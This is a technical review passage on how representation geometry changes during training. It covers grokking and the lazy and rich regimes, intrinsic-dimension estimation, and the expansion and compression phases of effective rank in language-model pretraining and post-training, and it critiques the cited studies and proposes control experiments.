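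The networks that Chou and colleagues studied may never have met Kumar's first condition. Most had standard initial weights and moderate widths, and were trained with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately. This setup does not guarantee a lazy start. Their results show that a network can grok while its features are changing, but they do not undermine the polynomial model, in which early training closely follows the initial kernel.

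On a looser version of the account, grokking occurs when a network fits its training data faster than it learns features that generalise. The two speeds described by Chou and colleagues are close to this version, and Kumar and colleagues also name the rate of feature learning as a main cause of the delay. The remaining disagreement is whether early feature learning is negligible or merely slow, and the answer may vary between networks.

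A network is in the lazy regime when the tangent kernel of the whole network stays nearly constant during training, whereas critical dimension measures how separable the classes are in the last layer. In the linear networks that started with a large readout, the kernel stayed nearly constant while the hidden layer reorganised around the task. A falling critical dimension therefore does not prove that a network has left the lazy regime, although Zheng and colleagues' kernel measurements are more direct evidence that their networks had.

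In *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues examined the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are the functions it favours. During overfitting, these eigenfunctions were spurious features that did not generalise. Later, the leading eigenfunctions aligned with the inputs that determined the answer. A measure of how far the kernel had moved would not distinguish these two stages.

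Researchers could settle the dispute by recording kernel change, D_LR and critical dimension at every checkpoint of the same networks, starting with Kumar's polynomial model. If critical dimension stayed flat in the polynomial model until generalisation began but fell early in the transformers, the two groups would be describing different routes to grokking. If it fell early in the polynomial model too, its fall would reflect something other than the end of lazy training.

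### Different changes in MLPs and transformers

Manifold radius and dimension decreased in both the MLPs and the transformers, so each class became more compact and spread along fewer directions. In the MLPs, centre alignment between classes rose and axis alignment fell, while the reverse happened in the transformers.

Lower centre alignment makes classes easier to separate, but *Two Speeds of Learning* is inconsistent about whether higher axis alignment helps. If it does, as the theory suggests, the changes in both alignments made separation harder in the MLPs and easier in the transformers. The MLPs' improvement would then have to come from their smaller radius and dimension.

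Chou and colleagues suggest that the two architectures learn different algorithms. The architectures also end in different operations, which could affect the alignments directly. The MLP for modular addition ends in a ReLU, whose outputs are never negative, so its class centres tend to point in similar directions. The transformer ends in a normalisation step that usually subtracts the average activity from each representation. Differences in alignment alone are therefore not enough to show that the algorithms differ.

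Chou and colleagues used a transfer test to examine more directly what the last layer contains. They froze the networks trained on addition and fitted a linear probe to predict a − b. Late in training, the probe did better on networks that had grokked than on the controls. Each sum modulo 113 comes from 56 pairs with 56 different differences, so a representation that contained only the sum would limit the probe to about 1.8% accuracy. Any higher accuracy shows that the classes had not fully collapsed to points.

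### Delayed generalisation on handwritten digits

Grokking on images may have a different cause from grokking on algorithmic tasks. In 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark reported it in an MLP with unusually large initial weights, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment with initial weights six times their normal size and concluded that the delayed generalisation was an artefact of the training recipe.

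Before test accuracy rose, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, so training was making the representation worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, which is direct evidence of an overfitted readout. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay and both warning signs disappeared.

The representation may have deteriorated because the initial output was so large. Multiplying the weights of all three layers by six multiplies the output of a ReLU network without biases by 216. Unless the experimenter subtracts this output, the network starts with very large errors that training must first correct. The large weights also make training lazier, and Kumar and colleagues removed the delay in the same example by lowering α without changing the weights. The two explanations are therefore compatible, because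 a lazy start can cause the delay even if early training also damages the representation.

Chou and colleagues also note that test accuracy ended at about 80%, while a support vector machine, a standard linear or kernel classifier, reaches nearly 98% on MNIST. That comparison is fair only if the support vector machine is also trained on 1,000 images. The control changed both the initial weights and the amount of data, so it does not show which change caused the deterioration.

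### The intrinsic dimension of a learned group

The usual estimators of intrinsic dimension fail on the waves that solve modular addition. In the exact solution, adding 1 to every number rotates the set of representations onto itself. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, proved that nearest-neighbour estimation breaks down on any finite set with this kind of symmetry.

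TwoNN uses the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. A rotation that carries one point to another preserves all distances, so every point has the same ratio. With a single frequency and p = 5, for example, the representations are the corners of a regular pentagon. Each corner has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so every ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and TwoNN has no line to fit.

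Adding noise produces an estimate, but not a meaningful one. The estimate rose as Kam and colleagues reduced the noise, and it never levelled off. A continuous torus gave a stable value near 2 under the same test. In a trained network with p = 47 and 64 hidden neurons, the estimate for the learned embeddings of the numbers was 68, more than the 64 dimensions of the space containing them. By TwoNN's formula, a median ratio of 1.01 implies a dimension of about 70. A network that learns the symmetry more exactly can therefore appear to have a higher intrinsic dimension.

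The same problem could affect brain recordings. Head-direction activity forms a ring with an intrinsic dimension of 1, but if an experimenter samples a perfectly symmetrical ring at equally spaced directions, the samples are again the corners of a regular polygon.

Linear dimension is well defined here, but it depends on how many frequencies the network uses. Each frequency takes two dimensions, so five equally strong frequencies give a participation ratio of 10. With p = 47, using all 23 frequencies equally gives a ratio of 46, and the points are then equally spaced, as in complete neural collapse. A network can be perfectly accurate with either five frequencies or all 23.

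Kam and colleagues used a participation ratio of frequency strengths to measure how many frequencies two-layer networks with a squared activation function used. This count predicted test loss well for p = 47 alone (R² = 0.90), but less well across eight values of p (R² = 0.59), where the network's width alone reached an R² of 0.917. Test loss varied by a factor of 2,500 among networks that used about 20 frequencies.

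Researchers found that random allocation explains most of the variation in the participation ratio, which measures the effective number of frequencies a network's neurons use. If each of h neurons picks one of K frequencies at random, with equal strength, the ratio is about hK/(h + K − 1). With 64 neurons, that gives about 17 for addition modulo 47 (K = 23) and 30 for addition modulo 113 (K = 56). The ratio therefore rises with the number of neurons and the number of available frequencies, even if the network has learned nothing more about addition.

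## Language models in pretraining and post-training

Large language models also pass through distinct geometric stages within a single training run. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, and post-training adapts it to follow instructions or solve problems. Li and colleagues measured the dimension of the representations throughout both. During pretraining, the dimension fell, rose and fell again, while the loss decreased almost steadily.

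### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues used checkpoints from two public families of models. The OLMo-2 models have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 trillion tokens. The Pythia models range from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. At each checkpoint, they passed 15,000 sequences of web text through the model and recorded the last layer's representation of the last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. They then calculated the effective rank and the exponent α of the eigenvalue decay.

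| Phase | Effective rank | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up collapse | Falls quickly | The model produces repetitive text that ignores the context |
| Expansion | Grows two- to threefold | Predictions increasingly match the statistics of short phrases |
| Compression | Falls | Accuracy on factual questions rises sharply |

The collapse happens at the start of training, while the learning rate is still increasing to its maximum. The exponent α falls during the expansion and rises during the compression, as variance concentrates in the strongest directions. Li and colleagues found the same sequence in intermediate layers and with different numbers of inputs, so the sampling bias that Chun and colleagues analysed is unlikely to explain it. The number of phases can vary, as OLMo-2-7B expanded and compressed again later in training.

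Comparing only the start and end of pretraining would miss these reversals. In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, Krishnagopal (2026) measured the path a representation takes during training in small networks. The length of the path divided by the distance between its endpoints predicted how much the representation would drift in further training, but the distance alone did not.

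### Short phrases, then factual answers

Li and colleagues measured memorisation by correlating the Pythia models' probabilities with those of an "∞-gram" model. This model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text, then predicts the next token from what followed that run. The correlation rose during the expansion, peaked towards the end of it, and then levelled off or fell slightly. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the run was five tokens or shorter 89% of the time, so the correlation mainly measures how closely the language model follows the statistics of short phrases.

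Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the compression. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, most of the improvement came during the compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases during the expansion and learn to use longer contexts during the compression.

The timing fits this account but does not show that the geometry caused the change in behaviour. In six models, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank across checkpoints ranged from −0.62 to −0.89. However, within one training run, any quantity that mostly falls will correlate negatively with any that mostly rises. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

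The sharp rise on TriviaQA could also come partly from the scoring. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model's chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.6. The chance of a fully correct answer then rises from 0.03 to 0.22, an eightfold increase, without any sudden change in the model. TriviaQA also tests factual knowledge, so higher accuracy does not necessarily mean a model makes better use of long contexts.

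### A small model that expands and compresses

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a two-layer linear model trained with cross-entropy loss. Let each row of H be the representation of one input, let W be the readout, and let A be the predicted probabilities minus the correct labels. With inputs that are perpendicular and have length 1, gradient descent with learning rate η follows

dH/dt = −ηAWᵀ

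dW/dt = −ηHᵀA

As in the simplified model of neural collapse, layers that start balanced, with HᵀH = WWᵀ, stay balanced, so they have the same singular values. Each singular value σᵢ then changes as

dσᵢ/dt = ηgᵢσᵢ

where gᵢ measures how strongly the current errors push along that direction.

Li and colleagues emphasise that strong directions grow faster because growth is proportional to σᵢ, but this alone cannot explain the compression. If gᵢ were the same for every direction, all the singular values would grow by the same factor and the effective rank would not change. The rank falls only if gᵢ is larger for the strong directions, and rises if it is larger for the weak ones.

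In the simulation, the model first separated the most frequent classes. The representation then expanded as predictions for those classes became more confident. Finally, the rare classes separated too. The representation had too few dimensions to give them new directions, so the model reused existing ones, and the stronger direction grew faster than the other.

The compression disappeared when all classes were equally frequent, and also when the representation had three dimensions for four classes, which is enough for four equally spaced class means. In both cases the effective rank kept growing. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the effective rank grew and quickly levelled off.

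Language models meet both conditions for compression, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary has many more tokens than the representation has dimensions. These controls show what produces compression in the small model, but they don't show that language models compress for the same reason. A more direct test would be to train language models on data with more even token frequencies and see whether compression weakens.

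### Removing the strongest directions

Li and colleagues also tested which directions in the representation the language models need. They measured accuracy on SciQ after removing the principal directions with the most variance, and again after keeping only those directions.

| Model | All directions | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
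| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Removing the ten strongest directions from OLMo-2-7B barely reduced its accuracy. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy to 0.155, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, and keeping the top 50 gave accuracy only slightly better than guessing. In Yadav's ResNet-18, by contrast, nine directions were enough to classify images into ten classes almost as accurately as the full representation.

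This is a problem for any measure that depends mainly on the largest eigenvalues. The participation ratio, for example, would barely change if the model lost hundreds of weak directions that it might need. Li and colleagues cite the removal test as a reason to use measures of the whole spectrum. But effective rank also gives more weight to strong directions, and neither measure shows which directions the readout uses.

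The test also complicates the explanation of the compression phase. Variance concentrates in the strongest directions during compression, yet removing the top 50 directions lowered SciQ accuracy by no more than 1.1 percentage points in any model. The improvement on SciQ during that phase therefore probably does not depend on information only in those directions.

### Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

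To study post-training, Li and colleagues followed a version of the language model Llama-3.1-8B called Tülu through three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce example responses to instructions. Effective rank rose steadily.
2. **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains the model on pairs of responses, making the one that people preferred more likely. Effective rank rose again.
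3. **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** rewards responses that a program can check, such as answers to mathematical problems. Effective rank fell steadily.

After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. A loss of diversity can produce this pattern. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With 16 attempts per problem, the first solves about 56% of the problems and the second 80%. With 256, the first solves nearly all of them and the second still solves 80%.

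Li and colleagues suggest that the compression limits the model's ability to explore different solutions. However, the three stages came in a fixed order and used different data, so the training objective is not the only possible cause of the opposite changes in rank.

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that the gains in reasoning come mainly from rank-one components of the weights. This does not determine whether the dimension of the representation rises or falls, because a rank-one change to a weight matrix can do either. For example, if three directions have equal variance, multiplying the weights for one of them by 3 lowers the participation ratio from 3 to about 1.5. Undoing that change is also a rank-one update, and it raises the ratio back to 3.

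The effect of fine-tuning can also differ between layers. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) examines hyperfitting, in which a model trains on a small dataset until its training loss is nearly zero. The effective dimension fell in the middle layers but rose by about 81 at layer 22, near the output. The same training run can therefore look like compression or expansion, depending on which layer is measured.

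Li and colleagues interpret the expansion during supervised fine-tuning as evidence of lazy learning. They connect this interpretation with earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, and suggest that the tangent kernel is nearly diagonal, so training on one example hardly affects the output for others. But lazy learning requires the kernel to stay nearly constant during training, and a nearly diagonal kernel can still change. In a strictly lazy network, the representation would barely move, so its effective rank should not rise much. Measuring the tangent kernel before and after fine-tuning would test the interpretation directly.

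### Replications in other models

*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026), from another group, also reports that effective rank rose early in training and later fell, with different timing in different layers. The models were smaller, with 254 million parameters, and were trained on about 100 billion tokens. The group saved a checkpoint only about every 0.4 billion tokens, so it could have missed a brief initial collapse.

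Some of these models first trained on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic. They ended with lower-rank representations than models trained only on ordinary text, and averaged 87.4% accuracy on 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3%. However, the logic training could have lowered the rank and raised the accuracy independently. The comparison may also favour the logic-trained models, because it included only tasks on which at least one model with symbolic pretraining reached 80%.

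The phases can also depend on the weights that training starts from. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-0.6B to forecast numerical series. When training started from random weights, effective rank initially collapsed in all layers, but a model already pretrained on language seemed to skip this collapse. An early collapse may therefore reflect how a random network begins to organise its representations, rather than a step that every new task requires.

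*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer et al., 2026) compares effective rank with performance in 108 small models with 4 million to 75 million parameters. Models whose last-token representations had a higher effective rank tended to have a higher loss, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Accounting for model size and the number of training tokens reduced the correlation to −0.01. These results compare finished models, so they do not contradict the phases within a training run, but they do show that effective rank alone is a poor guide to a model's performance.

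Strong weight decay raised the effective rank of both the readout weights and the last-token representations in these models, but it lowered the dimension of the features in the regression networks that Dong and colleagues studied. Weight decay can thus have opposite geometric effects in different kinds of network. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend experiments that change rank while keeping other factors fixed.

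*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that when Pythia models answer multiple-choice questions, effective rank falls in the middle layers and rises again near the output. Forcing the representation to have a low rank around the middle layers mainly disrupted the later geometry that the model used to compare answers. This is evidence that the geometry affects the computation, but the intervention concerns layers rather than training time, so it does not show what caused the phases of pretraining.

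### Varying the initial weights

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) manipulated richness in language models most directly, by changing the scale of the initial weights in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to a layer. The standard setting is γ = 0.5, and a larger γ gives smaller weights. With d = 2,048, increasing γ to 1 reduces the typical weight from 0.022 to 0.0005, a factor of about 45. The optimiser takes steps of roughly the same size in both cases, so each step changes the smaller weights far more proportionally.

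The group measured the stable rank of the weight matrices, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. With small initial weights, stable rank fell steeply at the start of training and then climbed, while with standard initial weights it started high and declined slowly.

Normalisation and attention hid much of the benefit of small weights in larger transformers. Normalisation divides each representation by its typical size, with a small constant, usually 0.00001, included to avoid dividing by zero. With γ = 1, the initial variance of the representation is only about 0.0000002, so the constant dominates and the initial scale has less effect. Attention focused too heavily on the first token. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, small weights at first lowered the loss by only 0.003. With a smaller constant and gates added to the attention layers, small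 weights raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 22.5% to 25.0%.

This experiment compares standard training with what is probably richer training, but it does not include a clearly lazy model. Hang and colleagues also measured the rank of the weights rather than the rank of the representations, and did not track the tangent kernel. Their results show that initial scale affects how training proceeds in language models, but they do not show whether the phases that Li and colleagues found depend on richness.

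### The missing lazy control

None of these studies pretrained a lazy language model for comparison. Roger and colleagues came closest. They froze the layers of a pretrained model and trained only its input embeddings and readout to forecast numerical series. This model reached a given error in less than half as many steps as a model whose weights were all trained from a random start, so the frozen layers already contained useful structure. But the experiment is not a strict lazy control, because changing the input embeddings also changes the representations in later layers.

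Without such a control, a rise or fall in dimension does not identify the regime. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* describes the rich regime as having task-specific, low-dimensional representations. By that standard, the expansion phase would look less rich than the compression phase, although the model learns quickly in both. Li and colleagues' small model starts with balanced layers, the condition that leads to rich learning in linear networks, and its representations go through both phases.

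The low-rank measure D_LR of Nam and colleagues would probably lead to the opposite conclusion about the same phase, even though low dimension and low D_LR both indicate rich learning in image classifiers. A language model has more possible outputs than neurons in its last layer, so its outputs can use every direction of the representation. D_LR then falls as the participation ratio rises. With 4,096 neurons, increasing the participation ratio from 40 to 120 lowers D_LR from 0.90 to 0.83, which would indicate richer learning.

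A suitable control would vary the output scale, as Simon and colleagues did in a small network. Researchers could train copies of one language model on the same text at several output scales, subtract the initial outputs, and record the tangent kernel and effective rank at every checkpoint. The kernel measurements would show which copies were lazy. Effective rank should hardly change in the laziest copies, so the intermediate scales would be the most informative. If the expansion grew steadily with richness, its size could help rank models trained on the same data. If it stayed about the same across a wide range of scales, it would mainly reflect the data and the loss function. The experiment would not require a large model, because Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters already show the phases.
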